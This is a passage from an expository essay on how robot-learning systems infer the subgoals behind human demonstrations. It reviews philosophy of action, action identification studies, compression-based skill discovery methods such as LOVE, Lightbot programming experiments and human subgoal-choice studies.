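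The dispute has limited bearing on how to judge a decomposition. Davidson would say that the woman's rinsing the mug and her cleaning it are one action under two descriptions, and Goldman would say they are two actions. On either view, she gets the mug clean by rinsing it, and a system that reports the rinse doesn't contradict one that reports the cleaning. Neither view settles which descriptions she had in mind, which is partly a question for psychology.

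### What people take themselves to be doing

In the 1980s the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory, a theory of how people describe their own actions. It calls these descriptions "identities". One identity is higher than another if it makes sense to say that a person does the first by doing the second. "Cleaning the house" is higher than "washing the floors" and lower than "preparing for guests". Low identities describe how someone does something, and high ones describe why they do it or what effect it has.

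The theory has three principles. People keep an action going by following whichever identity is foremost in their minds. When both a higher and a lower identity are available, they tend to adopt the higher one. When they can't carry out the action under the higher identity, they switch to a lower one. For example, an unskilled cook may set out to make a meal and soon be thinking about finding the kettle.

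Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984), in *The Emergence of Action*, report a study of weddings that fits this pattern. The researchers collected the 30 most common descriptions of what people do when getting married, then telephoned people at different stages and asked how well each description applied. A month before the wedding, people favored descriptions like "expressing my love". The day before, they favored "hiring a photographer" and "saying vows". A month afterwards, they again favored high-level descriptions, but the new favorite was "getting problems". The study compared different groups of people at each stage, so it doesn't track how any one person's view changed. Wegner and colleagues also note that the study shows only the sequence, not its cause.

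They tried to produce the shifts in two experiments. In the first, 61 students listed either things they do as a *result* of going to college or things they do as a *part* of it. They then read a fake news article reporting that college either improves or impairs later sex life, and rated how far they believed it on a scale from 3 to 21. Students who had listed parts, such as studying, believed the article more. They averaged 11.9 for the "improves" version and 11.4 for the "impairs" version, compared with 10.9 and 8.3 for students who had listed results. Even the higher averages were near the middle of the scale, so those students were open to the new description but didn't really adopt it.

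In the second experiment, 40 regular coffee drinkers drank decaffeinated coffee in the laboratory. Some had ordinary cups, and others had cups fixed on top of a tin can full of rocks, about 20 centimeters high and half a kilogram in weight. In a separate check with 32 students, the awkward cups raised ratings of low-level descriptions such as "swallowing" relative to other descriptions. The coffee drinkers then filled in a leading questionnaire that suggested either that coffee makes people seek stimulation or that it makes them avoid it. Finally, they set the volume of some music on a scale from 1 to 7.

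| Suggestion in the questionnaire | Ordinary cup | Awkward cup |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee makes people seek stimulation | 4.22 | 5.47 |
| Coffee makes people avoid stimulation | 5.20 | 4.03 |

The drinkers with awkward cups followed the suggestion. With ordinary cups the difference was in the opposite direction but was not statistically significant. The groups had only 8 to 13 people each. The evidence for the step in between is weaker, because drinkers with awkward cups were not reliably more certain of the questionnaire's statements overall, and the difference on the one item about music fell short of significance.

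There may still be a fact about what a person is doing. The theory assumes that one identity is usually uppermost at a given moment and guides what the person does next. But the findings suggest that the uppermost identity can change during an action, and that a question can help change it. Asking students to list the parts of going to college made them rate its low-level descriptions higher. Asking a demonstrator for her steps may likewise lead her to think about the action at a different level than before.

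Equipment might have a similar effect. Someone operating a robot arm by remote control for the first time is much like someone with a cup on a can of rocks. She may be thinking about closing the gripper when she would normally think about washing up. With practice, she should return to thinking about the larger task. Wegner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which novices usually thought about an action at low levels, and they suggest that skilled people rarely do. People also seem to differ in the level at which they usually describe actions, which Vallacher and Wegner (1989), in *Levels of Personal Agency*, measured with a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. So two people could make the same movements with the same mug while one thinks about the handle and the other about the guests.

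### Rival patterns

Anscombe's levels are compatible with one another. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues, more radically, that two accounts of a person's beliefs and intentions could conflict without either being the correct one.

Dennett starts with pictures made of 900 printed dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming bars that random errors obscure to varying degrees. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Transmitting "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are too many errors. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, an idea that also underlies the use of description length to choose among decompositions. He thinks we describe people very compactly in this way when we talk about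 what they want and intend. Such talk lets us predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at him, without tracing the light to his eyes and the signals along his nerves.

A short description has to treat some details as noise, and people can differ over which ones. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich, and Jones may do better because his simpler method lets him place more bets.

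Suppose Brown and Jones both interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts mostly agree, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's doesn't. If she does, Brown's account seems to be the right one. But Jones can count this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. If their records stay about equally good in the long run and neither can find a way to improve, Dennett holds that no deeper fact would make one account the description of her real beliefs. He contrasts this with Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The two scales never lead to different predictions about the weather, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will kill herself.

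Dennett thinks some interpretations are wrong. Suppose someone insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, since she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then needs another story to explain why she mistook bullets for chocolates. An account that can be kept only by adding such stories is wrong.

The paper's second set of pictures may be its most useful part for task decomposition. A program made the first set by printing sharp-edged bars and then adding errors. For the second, Dennett started with dots scattered thickly around five positions and thinly between them, so the process had no edges in it. He then repeatedly applied a rule that turned small groups of dots all black or all white, according to the majority, and bars with fairly sharp edges appeared. Something similar could happen when people divide their own activity into steps. Dennett endorses the suggestion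 that putting thoughts into words makes them seem more definite than the processes behind them, because words are discrete. A demonstrator who reports "I carried it over, then I rinsed it" may be describing a gradual change as a sharp one.

Dennett says he aims only to show that his view is "quite possibly right". Ella is invented, and her example doesn't show that any real demonstrator has two equally good rival plans. His standard for a real pattern is also easy to meet. Dividing the mug recording by grip would meet it, since "empty hand, full hand, empty hand" is a compact summary of what the fingers did. A decomposition can therefore be a real pattern in the movements without being the plan behind them.

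### Plans as causes

A realist about plans would say that Jones and Brown overlook Ella's state of mind, which either includes the intention or doesn't, and which affects what she does. The best-developed account of such states is Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans that help people reason about what to do and organize their activities over time.

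According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, once a person adopts a plan, it governs her further behavior, and she needs a special reason to give it up. She must also fill in the details when the time comes. She must be able to carry out all her plans together, and they must make sense given her beliefs.

These demands make plans easier to detect. Suppose the drying rack is full. If the woman plans to leave the mug somewhere to dry, she will look for a towel or clear a space. If she plans only to get it off the table, she will put it on the counter and go. The two plans may produce the same recording on an ordinary day, but they would lead her to act differently when something goes wrong.

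*Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2015) reviews the evidence and concludes that conscious thoughts do influence behavior, though perhaps not in the way many people have supposed. This supports the realist against anyone who thinks that plans describe actions without influencing them, but it doesn't show that a plan divides into particular parts, as a decomposition requires.

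Dennett could accept most of this. He insists that intentions have causal powers, and that finding a pattern that predicts behavior is one way to find them. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a crowd because of what people take it to mean, and it will draw a bigger one in New York than in Tokyo. The remaining disagreement is over whether two rival accounts of a plan could fit equally well after every possible test. For most household tasks that seems unlikely if the accounts describe the plan at the same level, since the demonstrator's response to a full rack or a broken tap would usually fit one better than the other.

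Indeterminacy is more plausible below the level of the plan, and Bratman's own account gives a reason for it. If plans start out sketchy, the woman may pick up the mug without having decided whether to rinse it once or twice, or whether to shake it before putting it down. Until she decides, there is no fact about which of these steps her plan contains. If a researcher finds a shake in the recording and attributes it to her original plan, more data about that plan could not correct the mistake, because the plan left that step undecided.

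### Level, time and person

"Carry, rinse, place" and "get it clean, leave it to dry" can both be correct descriptions of the same action, so a claim that a decomposition is the demonstrator's own needs to state its level of description. Annotators who divide the same video into finer and coarser steps may not disagree. A decomposition can still be wrong at its own level if it includes steps the demonstrator didn't do on purpose or links steps to the wrong purpose.

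A claim about what a demonstrator intended also needs to specify a time. The woman on the phone set out to clear the table, may have been thinking only about the tap when she was at the sink, and later reported washing a mug. Each of these could accurately describe how she saw the task at that moment.

Finally, a claim about what was intended has to identify who intended it. Robot learning datasets often pool recordings from many people, who may differ in skill and in the level at which they habitually think. A decomposition that fits the pooled recordings well might match some of those people's plans, or nobody's. "The task consists of reaching, grasping, carrying and rinsing" doesn't specify whose plan it describes. "While she was carrying the mug, this demonstrator was taking it to be washed" is specific enough to be false, and someone could test it by turning off the water and watching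 what she does.

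## Compression as a rule for choosing a decomposition

Most systems can't intervene in a task and watch what happens. They have a fixed set of recordings and need a rule for choosing among the decompositions that fit them. Several systems choose the decomposition that gives the shortest description of the recordings. This rule applies the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 and which treats learning as finding regularities that make data shorter to describe.

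### Two-part description length

Imagine sending a set of recordings to someone who has never seen them. The sender first transmits a list of skills, then spells out each recording as a sequence of skills from the list. The description length is the total:

L(*D*) = L(*M*) + L(*D* | *M*)

L(*M*) is the length of the skill list and L(*D* | *M*) is the length of the recordings *D* once the receiver has the list. An item that occurs with probability *p* has a code length of −log *p*, so common skills get short codes. Lengths are in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

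The two parts penalize the two useless extremes that likelihood allows. With one-step skills, each recording becomes a long string of names, and with a separate skill for each recording, the list has to contain all the recordings. The shortest total usually comes from skills between these extremes, such as "rinse", that appear in many recordings.

### The LOVE objective

LOVE (Learning Options via Compression), the method of Jiang and colleagues, minimizes only L(*D* | *M*). It learns a policy and a stopping rule for each skill. With these in hand, a receiver can rebuild a trajectory from the names of the skills that start at each boundary, so only those names need coding. The average cost per trajectory is

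*n* × H, where H = −Σ *p*(*z*) ln *p*(*z*)

Here *n* is the average number of skills in a trajectory, *p*(*z*) is the share of all skill uses that go to skill *z*, and H is the entropy of that distribution, which is the average code length needed to name one skill. Training minimizes the code length while keeping the model's fit (a bound on the likelihood) above a set level. Without that limit, using a single skill for everything would give the minimum code length, zero.

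Jiang and colleagues leave minimizing the length of the list directly to future work. They point to evidence that training neural networks tends to favor simple solutions anyway.

They first tried the objective on sequences of colored frames with no actions. Each sequence has six patterns, and each pattern is three frames of one color: yellow with probability 0.4, blue with 0.4 and green with 0.2. The baseline, VTA (variational temporal abstraction), has the same structure but maximizes only the likelihood bound. LOVE placed its boundaries better than VTA, although the two fitted about equally well. Average losses were 2,838 for LOVE and 2,868 for VTA, a gap smaller than the spread between VTA's runs.

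The second test used a grid world in which an agent must pick up three objects in a given order. A search program produced 2,000 efficient demonstrations, and the researchers counted a boundary as correct if it separated one trip to an object from the next. The table gives precision (the share of proposed boundaries that were correct), recall (the share of correct boundaries that the method found) and F1, which combines the two.

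| Test and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, VTA | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Colors, LOVE | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Grid, Discovery of Deep Options | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grid, the same with a minimum skill length | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Grid, VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Grid, VTA with a minimum skill length | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Grid, LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The two likelihood methods ended a skill after nearly every step in the grid, which finds all the correct boundaries along with many wrong ones. To help LOVE avoid this, Jiang and colleagues required every skill to last at least three steps during training, because training tended to get stuck on one-step skills even though LOVE's objective ranks them poorly. The same minimum barely improved the other methods, so it can't account for most of LOVE's advantage.

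LOVE scored 0.92 for boundaries, but its skills didn't match the subgoals. The search program was always heading for a particular object, such as a tree or a diamond, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that each of LOVE's skills picked up every type of object about equally often. The skills differed by the object's location, with one specializing in objects above the agent and another in objects up and to the right. This makes sense as compression, because the demonstrations left out the list of objects to collect, so the model only had to encode where the agent went. Similarly, a robot could learn "fetch whatever is on the left" from the mug recording and still put its boundaries in the right places.

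### Patterns, pairs and whole sequences

The color test is simple enough to work out by hand. Naming one pattern costs

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.055 nats

so six patterns cost about 6.33 nats. LOVE came very close to this, at 6.34 on average, while VTA's skills cost 7.58.

Now suppose that each skill covers two patterns in a row. There are nine possible pairs. The four made only of yellow and blue have probability 0.16 each, the four with exactly one green have 0.08 each, and green followed by green has 0.04. Naming a pair costs

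4 × 0.16 × 1.833 + 4 × 0.08 × 2.526 + 0.04 × 3.219 ≈ 2.110 nats

and a sequence contains three pairs, which again comes to 6.33 nats. This is no coincidence. The entropy of two independent draws is the sum of their entropies, so halving the number of skills exactly doubles the cost of naming each one. Making the whole sequence a single skill also costs 6.33 nats, although the list would then need 3⁶ = 729 entries.

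LOVE's objective therefore doesn't distinguish the three patterns from the nine pairs. The model in this experiment allowed ten skills, so it could have represented all nine pairs. However, coding each of the 18 frames separately would take 19 nats. In this example, the rule penalizes boundaries that are too frequent but not ones that are too rare.

LOVE's errors on the colors are also what would be expected if it sometimes merged neighboring patterns. Nearly every boundary it proposed was correct, but it missed about one in seven of the true boundaries. When Jiang and colleagues let the training procedure adjust the weight on compression automatically, F1 rose to 0.99. The objective did not favor the separate patterns, so something else in the training must have, perhaps the bias toward simple solutions.

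Counting the description length of the skill list would break the tie. If each frame of a skill takes ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats to write down, the three patterns (9 frames) take 9.9 nats and the nine pairs (54 frames) take 59.3. The sequences take the same number of nats to encode with either list, so the three patterns give the shorter total description however many sequences there are.

In real behavior, the draws are rarely independent, so the chosen decomposition can depend on the amount of data. Suppose blue followed yellow slightly more often than chance, so that coding in pairs saved 0.1 nats per sequence. The longer list takes an extra 49.4 nats to encode, so single patterns would give the shorter total code for up to 494 sequences, and pairs would give it after that. Recording more sequences could change the chosen decomposition even if the demonstrators had planned each pattern separately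 throughout.

Merging can go much further than pairs. If one policy can reproduce every recording from the state alone, a single all-purpose skill has a description length of zero under LOVE. That was impossible in the grid world, where the same state could lead to different objects. But if everyone in a kitchen washes up in the same way, a single "wash up" skill would fit perfectly and take no bits to name, even if each person had been pursuing three subgoals. This kind of compression finds boundaries only where the recordings differ from one another.

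Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* that, on much harder tasks that need long-horizon reasoning, an agent trained with LOVE's objective may still treat a whole trajectory as one skill. To address this, they have a large language model cut each trajectory into pieces of at most five actions. The learner can merge these pieces but not split them. Their objective also keeps a description length term, but the language model determines where boundaries are possible.

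### Charging for the list

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training language-model agents that does include the list in the description length. The method starts with a small set of basic skills, which the researchers define by hand from the verbs in the agent's commands. There are five in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. A greedy procedure then looks for phrases of up to four basic skills that recur in the agent's successful attempts, and adds a phrase to the list only if the total description length falls.

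In ALFWorld, writing down a phrase of length ℓ takes ℓ log₂ 5 + log₂ 4 bits, so a four-step phrase takes 11.3 bits. Each use of an entry, whether a basic skill or a phrase, takes log₂ of the number of entries. With only the five basic skills, an eight-step attempt takes 8 × 2.32 = 18.6 bits. Adding one four-step phrase raises the bits per entry to 2.58, but an attempt that contains the phrase now needs only five entries, or 12.9 bits. Two such attempts save enough bits to offset the 11.3 bits for writing down the phrase.

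However, an attempt without the phrase takes 2.1 more bits to encode, because the list is longer. If fewer than about 27% of attempts contain the phrase, adding it never shortens the total encoding. A routine that only a minority of demonstrators follow can therefore be a real unit for them and still be left off the list.

Xu and colleagues had a similar problem in a cooking game. To stabilize the list of phrases, they extracted phrases from a store of past successes as well as from the current batch. Simple recipes dominated the store, and removing it raised the success rate on hard recipes from 9.0% to 18.5%. They attribute the lower rate to the store biasing the list toward phrases from easy games, and away from the interleaved cutting and cooking that hard recipes need.

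The method also uses the list to train the agent, giving a successful attempt less reward if it takes more phrases to encode. With small language models, this raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld scenes from 79.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 93.3%. With a plain penalty on the number of steps, success reached 91.8%. In the cooking game, however, the step penalty lowered success from 75.0% to 64.0%, mainly because agents burned food that was already cooked, while the compression penalty raised it to 81.7%. These results are good reasons to train agents this way, but they are not evidence that compression finds the plan behind an existing recording, because the training pushes the agent toward behavior that the list describes well.

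### Programs that people write

Two studies used the game Lightbot to test whether people divide tasks in the way that gives the shortest description. The player writes a program that steers a robot around a grid to switch on lights. The program can contain subroutines, which are named sequences of instructions that it can reuse, so researchers can see how the player divided the task.

Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, designed puzzles in which the shortest route and the shortest program differ. In one puzzle, a 46-action solution needs at least 29 instructions, while an 87-action solution needs only 22. They assigned 164 people without programming experience to four groups. Two groups could use subroutines and two could not. Within each pair, one group earned more for shorter solutions and the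 other received a fixed bonus.

People without subroutines found the shortest possible route in 61% of solutions when they were paid for short routes and 55% when they weren't. People with subroutines made the robot take longer routes but wrote shorter programs, even when they weren't paid for brevity. People with neither subroutines nor an incentive showed a hint of the same preference. On two of the three puzzles built to test this, their routes contained more repeated structure than those of people paid for short routes, but the difference was barely significant and might reflect less effort.

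Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, compared description length with other explanations. They analyzed 1,668 programs by 171 people for ten puzzles, and paid more for shorter programs. In one puzzle, the most common route took 22 actions, and people wrote it as three different programs:

- 50 people used one subroutine three times, in a program of 15 instructions. Two of the three uses came right after a left turn.
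- 3 people put the left turn and the subroutine together in a second subroutine, which also gave 15 instructions.
- 3 people moved the left turn into the original subroutine. They could then call it in fewer places, and the program needed 18 instructions.

An observer would see the robot take the same 22 actions under each program. The programs differ in whether they group the turn with the actions after it, and choosing a segmentation means deciding this. The first two programs have the same description length, so description length can't explain why one was so much more popular. A system that always reported the popular program would be wrong about the other six people.

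In another puzzle, more people wrote the longer of two programs that produced the same 20 actions. Nineteen wrote a program of 16 instructions that relied on one short subroutine, and three wrote a program of 15 instructions with more subroutines, each used less often.

Correa and colleagues explain such choices by a preference for reuse. In their model, someone who has made *n* subroutine calls, *n*ₖ of them to subroutine *k*, calls *k* next with probability *n*ₖ / (*n* + *α*) and creates a new subroutine with probability *α* / (*n* + *α*). At *α* = 1, calling one subroutine three times has probability 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, while calling one twice and then creating another has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. With their illustrative settings, the program that 19 people chose is about 11 times as probable under the model as the shorter one.

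They fitted the models to all the programs and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter.

| Model of how people choose programs | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43,419 |
| Fewest instructions (description length) | 33,582 |
| Fewest actions | 31,769 |
| Fewest instructions and fewest actions | 30,549 |
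| Reuse | 26,987 |
| Reuse and fewest actions | 25,680 |

Description length predicts the programs people wrote much better than chance but worse than reuse does, even though the payments rewarded short programs. It also predicts worse than a count of the robot's actions, which seems to conflict with the title of the earlier paper. In one puzzle, ten people wrote a 13-instruction program that saved the robot a step, and nobody wrote the 12-instruction program that the researchers' search had found.

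The experiment supports one way of measuring length over another, and isn't evidence against compression in general. The description length model assigns the same length to every instruction, but any model that assigns probabilities to programs also defines a code, in which a program's length is minus the logarithm of its probability. In the code that corresponds to the reuse model, a subroutine takes fewer bits the more often it has already appeared. LOVE's entropy term likewise favors using a few skills often. So "choose the shortest description" is incomplete unless it specifies the code.

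### Subroutines that save nothing

Before fitting the models, Correa and colleagues edited the programs so that they could match them with programs generated by their own search procedure. In 461 of the 1,668 programs (28%), they replaced subroutines that the program called only once with the instructions inside them. These subroutines appeared despite the payments for brevity, even though the call makes a program one instruction longer.

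Some of these may be leftovers from editing. Others may mark a part of the task that the player thought of as a unit, as a cook might write the heading "make the sauce" in a recipe with only one sauce. This matters for task decomposition because many subgoals occur only once. The woman with the mug rinses it once, so a rule that creates units only when they recur would not separate the rinse in a single recording.

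The tidying also rewrote 221 programs so that they used their subroutines as often as possible, which could favor the reuse model. Correa and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the original programs. The reuse model still fit better, with a BIC of 31,436 against 36,869 for description length. But the fitted *α* rose from 4.2 to 68, indicating a much stronger tendency to create new subroutines. After one subroutine call, the probability that the next call goes to the same subroutine fell from 19% to about 1.4%. Correa and colleagues suggest that the single-use subroutines could explain the higher *α*.

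A Lightbot program is a good record of a written plan, but people don't normally write programs for everyday tasks such as washing up. Correa and colleagues caution that the visible subroutines may encourage reuse, and that they can't be sure how the programs relate to the representations people use when they act. Players also never perform the actions themselves. The results apply most directly to the plans people would report in a format with slots for reusable parts.

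### Prior experience

The shortest description also depends on what the describer already knows. A musician can describe the notes D, E, F, G as "up three steps from D", while someone who has never heard a scale may have to list four separate notes. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a model of how people learn melodies. The model has one library of reusable patterns for the current melody and another for those that have been useful across melodies. A pattern already in a library takes little memory to store and is easy to find, so what someone learns early affects how they divide up what comes later.

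Zhou and colleagues asked 96 people to learn melodies in segments of about 15 notes and play each segment back from memory. People responded more slowly where the model began a new pattern, as expected if starting a new unit takes extra effort. Boundaries from a simpler model that looks only for repeated notes also predicted slowing. When the researchers fitted five models to each person's choices, the model with two libraries fitted best for 53 of the 96 people.

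Response times give evidence of how a person divides a task while acting, without relying on self-report. This evidence is indirect, because a pause can have other causes, such as an awkward interval. Zhou and colleagues also didn't vary the order in which people encountered the same material and leave that to future work, so the claim that order shapes the division rests more on the model than on a direct comparison.

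If the claim is right, two people could perform the same actions but divide them differently because they have washed dishes in different kitchens. Compressing a pooled dataset produces one list of skills for everyone. That list reflects regularities across the dataset, and it may not be the shortest list for any individual demonstrator, given their own experience.

### Goals and planning errors

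All of these methods compress behavior, including its mistakes. If demonstrators often turn the tap the wrong way first, a compressed "rinse" skill will include the wrong turn without marking it as an error. Inferring what people intended requires separating their goals from the flaws in how they pursue them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a preference for simplicity can't separate the two.

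They treat a person's behavior as the output of a planner applied to a goal. The planner represents how the person turns goals into actions, with all their biases and slips. For any behavior, some pairs of planner and goal are obviously wrong but fit perfectly:

- a perfect planner whose only goal is to perform exactly the actions that the person performs;
- a planner that produces those actions whatever the goal, together with no goal at all;
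- a planner that always does the worst thing for its goal, together with the goal of avoiding exactly those actions.

Each of these absurd pairs is almost as short as the shortest program that generates the behavior, because it adds only a few fixed instructions to that program. No pair can be much shorter than that program, since running the pair's planner on its goal regenerates the behavior. So the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. The sensible pair, in which the woman wants a clean mug and sometimes fumbles with the tap, has to specify both what she wants and how she fails, so it may well be longer.

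More data doesn't help, because the argument applies even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Turning off the water can show that the woman behaves as though she wants the mug clean, but it can't rule out a planner that has no goals and responds to a dry tap the same way.

One reply is that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, where that preference has worked well. A physicist could also write every event in the history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty. The useful laws are short because they cover many events, and one planner that explains thousands of people pursuing different goals should likewise be shorter than a separate list of actions for each person. This is a good point against anyone who concludes that we can learn nothing about behavior from simplicity. But the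 shortest program for all those people might contain a shared planner and separate goals, and someone could still relabel the whole program as "a planner with no goal" by adding a few bits. Simplicity may let us identify the parts of the program but not which part is the goal.

A second reply is that "about as simple" means only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, so the sensible pair might still be the shortest in a given language. Someone would have to show this for a particular language and justify choosing that language. Two plausible decompositions may differ by only a few bits, so a small constant could easily reverse their order.

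Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer must add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that behavior alone can't supply them. Nakahashi and colleagues make such an assumption by fixing a planner that usually takes the best step toward its current subgoal. Simplicity is then needed only for choosing among lists of subgoals, which is a more manageable problem. The accuracy of the inferred subgoals therefore depends on how well the assumed planner matches the way demonstrators plan.

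Researchers can also try to measure the planner. If an experimenter tells people which items to fetch, a detour that doesn't help them do so is probably an error, and the frequency of such detours shows how reliably people plan. The experimenter could then use this estimate of reliability to interpret recordings of people whose goals are unknown. This still assumes that people make the same kinds of errors when they choose their own goals as when someone else assigns them.

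## Experiments in which the subgoals are known or reported

An inferred decomposition is easiest to check when an experimenter assigned the subgoals or the person doing the task reported them. Researchers have done both kinds of experiment, mostly with simple navigation tasks.

### Assigned item lists

Nakahashi and colleagues tested their warehouse model on 29 adults from an online work platform. The warehouse has nine items in three rows, and a delivery can include at most one item from each row, so there are 63 possible non-empty item lists. Participants learned the rules by doing an example job. Then, for each of 22 more jobs, they saw eight paths to one destination and decided how many item lists the job had and which items were on each.

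The researchers compared the share of participants who chose each list with the probability the model gave it. They did the same for three simpler models.

| Model | How it treats the eight paths | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian subgoal model | Lets several paths share a list | 0.973 |
| Independent | Uses the same planner but judges each path alone | 0.644 |
| Copy | Assumes that every item a worker passed was on the list | 0.495 |
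| Logical possibility | Scores a list by the share of paths that complete it | 0.267 |

In the job with the detour to item 5, the simpler models make errors because the workers also pass other items. The copy model includes those items in the list it infers. The logical possibility model also gives them some weight, because a path that passes one item in each row completes seven different lists. In the Bayesian model, wanting item 5 is enough to explain the extra steps, so the workers may have passed the other items by accident.

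When there is no detour, the inference depends on coincidences. Suppose a worker who doesn't need item 1 would still pass it on one trip in three. A single trip past item 1 is then 3 to 1 evidence that the worker needs it, but the evidence is just as strong for every other item on the route if the same chance applies to them. If four trips all pass item 1 while the other items vary, the evidence for item 1 grows to 81 to 1. The independent model can't combine evidence across trips, which is its only difference from the Bayesian model.

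The researchers set the item lists and prepared paths to match them, so the paths don't come from demonstrators following their own plans. The correlation of 0.973 therefore shows that the model infers subgoals much as human observers do, but not that either can recover a real demonstrator's plan. People and the model could make the same mistake about a task and still agree. The participants also knew that item lists existed and how long they could be, which is more than an observer in a kitchen would know.

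In a second experiment, Nakahashi and colleagues tested more directly whether their method recovers assigned subgoals, but with simulated workers. Each worker had an assigned list of items. A simulated helper learned the possible lists from earlier paths, watched the worker set off, guessed an item and went to fetch it. The worker's score fell with every extra step. With only a few earlier paths to learn from, helpers that used the Bayesian model did almost as well as helpers that knew the lists. This is good evidence that the method works when people plan roughly as it assumes. However, the simulated workers always took the best step toward their subgoals, and Nakahashi and colleagues call their scenarios "extremely simplistic" compared with real human behavior.

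More recent studies use richer tasks, but participants still infer someone else's plan rather than report their own. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 participants watched an agent act on a set of building blocks and judged which of two finished structures it intended to build. The model's preferences correlated strongly with the participants' judgments. Here too, the researchers fixed the possible goals in advance.

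### Subgoals that people report

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, asked people about their own subgoals. Participants moved between eight locations, shown as icons in a circle. They could see only the connections from their current location, although a full map appeared from time to time. The connections varied between participants. The researchers drew 30 layouts at random from the 1,676 that had enough long trips for the experiment, out of 11,117 possible connected layouts of eight locations. They analyzed data from 806 people, after excluding those whose later routes were very inefficient.

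Each person made 30 long trips, with one-step trips in between to even out how often they visited each location. They then answered three kinds of question:

- The route question gave a start and a destination and asked for a location they would visit on the way.
- The subgoal question asked which location they would set as a subgoal for the same trip. They could click on the destination if they would set none.
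- The teleportation question asked which location they would choose for instant teleportation if they did the task again.

People answered the route and subgoal questions for ten trips each and the teleportation question once. The shares of people who chose each location correlated at 0.98 between the route and subgoal questions, but at 0.58 between either of these and the teleportation question. The 0.98 is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't measure how often individuals gave the same answer to both questions. The teleportation answers are noisier because each person gave only one.

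In an earlier experiment, Solway and colleagues asked people where to put a bus stop for making deliveries, and they overwhelmingly chose locations that connect two halves of the map. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, calculated that no subgoal would have made planning easier on that map. They suggested that choosing a bus stop might not involve the process people use to divide a task. If so, asking people which locations are useful may not reveal their plans.

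### Theories of which subgoals people choose

Correa and colleagues' own theory is that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. Each subgoal's score is the number of steps to it plus the time it takes to work out the route. The best set of subgoals has the lowest total score, averaged over all the trips someone might make.

The effort of working out a route depends on how people search. Iterative deepening checks all routes of one step, then starts again and checks all routes of up to two steps, and so on. If every location leads to two new ones and the destination is four steps away, this search may have to consider 2 + 6 + 14 + 30 = 52 locations. With a subgoal halfway, it needs two searches of two steps, which consider at most 8 locations each, or 16 in all. A subgoal doesn't help someone who wanders at random until they arrive.

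The table shows how much better several theories predict people's answers than random guessing does. The numbers are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better. They can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Which locations people choose | Route question | Subgoal question | Teleportation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those on the most shortest paths (betweenness centrality) | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
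| Those that make planning cheapest, with iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Those that make planning cheapest, with breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Borders between parts that give the shortest description of good routes | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Borders between densely connected regions | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Those the person visited most often | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
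| Those that make planning cheapest, with random wandering | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location lies on shortest paths between other locations, fits best for all three questions. The amount of computation needed to plan with iterative deepening comes second, and the two make similar predictions. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like betweenness as a shortcut to planning with little computation. Computing betweenness exactly requires finding all the shortest paths, though, so it is an open question how people would do this.

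Solway and colleagues' 2014 theory, a version of the compression rule based on the shortest description, does much better than chance but worse than planning cost in a preregistered comparison. Part of the gap may come from translation, since the theory divides a map into regions and someone has to decide which location at a border counts as the subgoal. Still, this is a second kind of task, after Lightbot, in which description length is a reasonable but not the best predictor of how people divide tasks.

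### What a path reveals about a reported subgoal

Some of the trips in the questions matched trips that the same person had made earlier. This let Correa and colleagues check whether people had passed through the locations they later named. The analysis included only trips where the person took a shortest path and had more than one to choose from. The path was consistent with the answer to the subgoal question 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if people had chosen among the shortest paths at random. For the route question, the figures were 70.6% and 65.2%.

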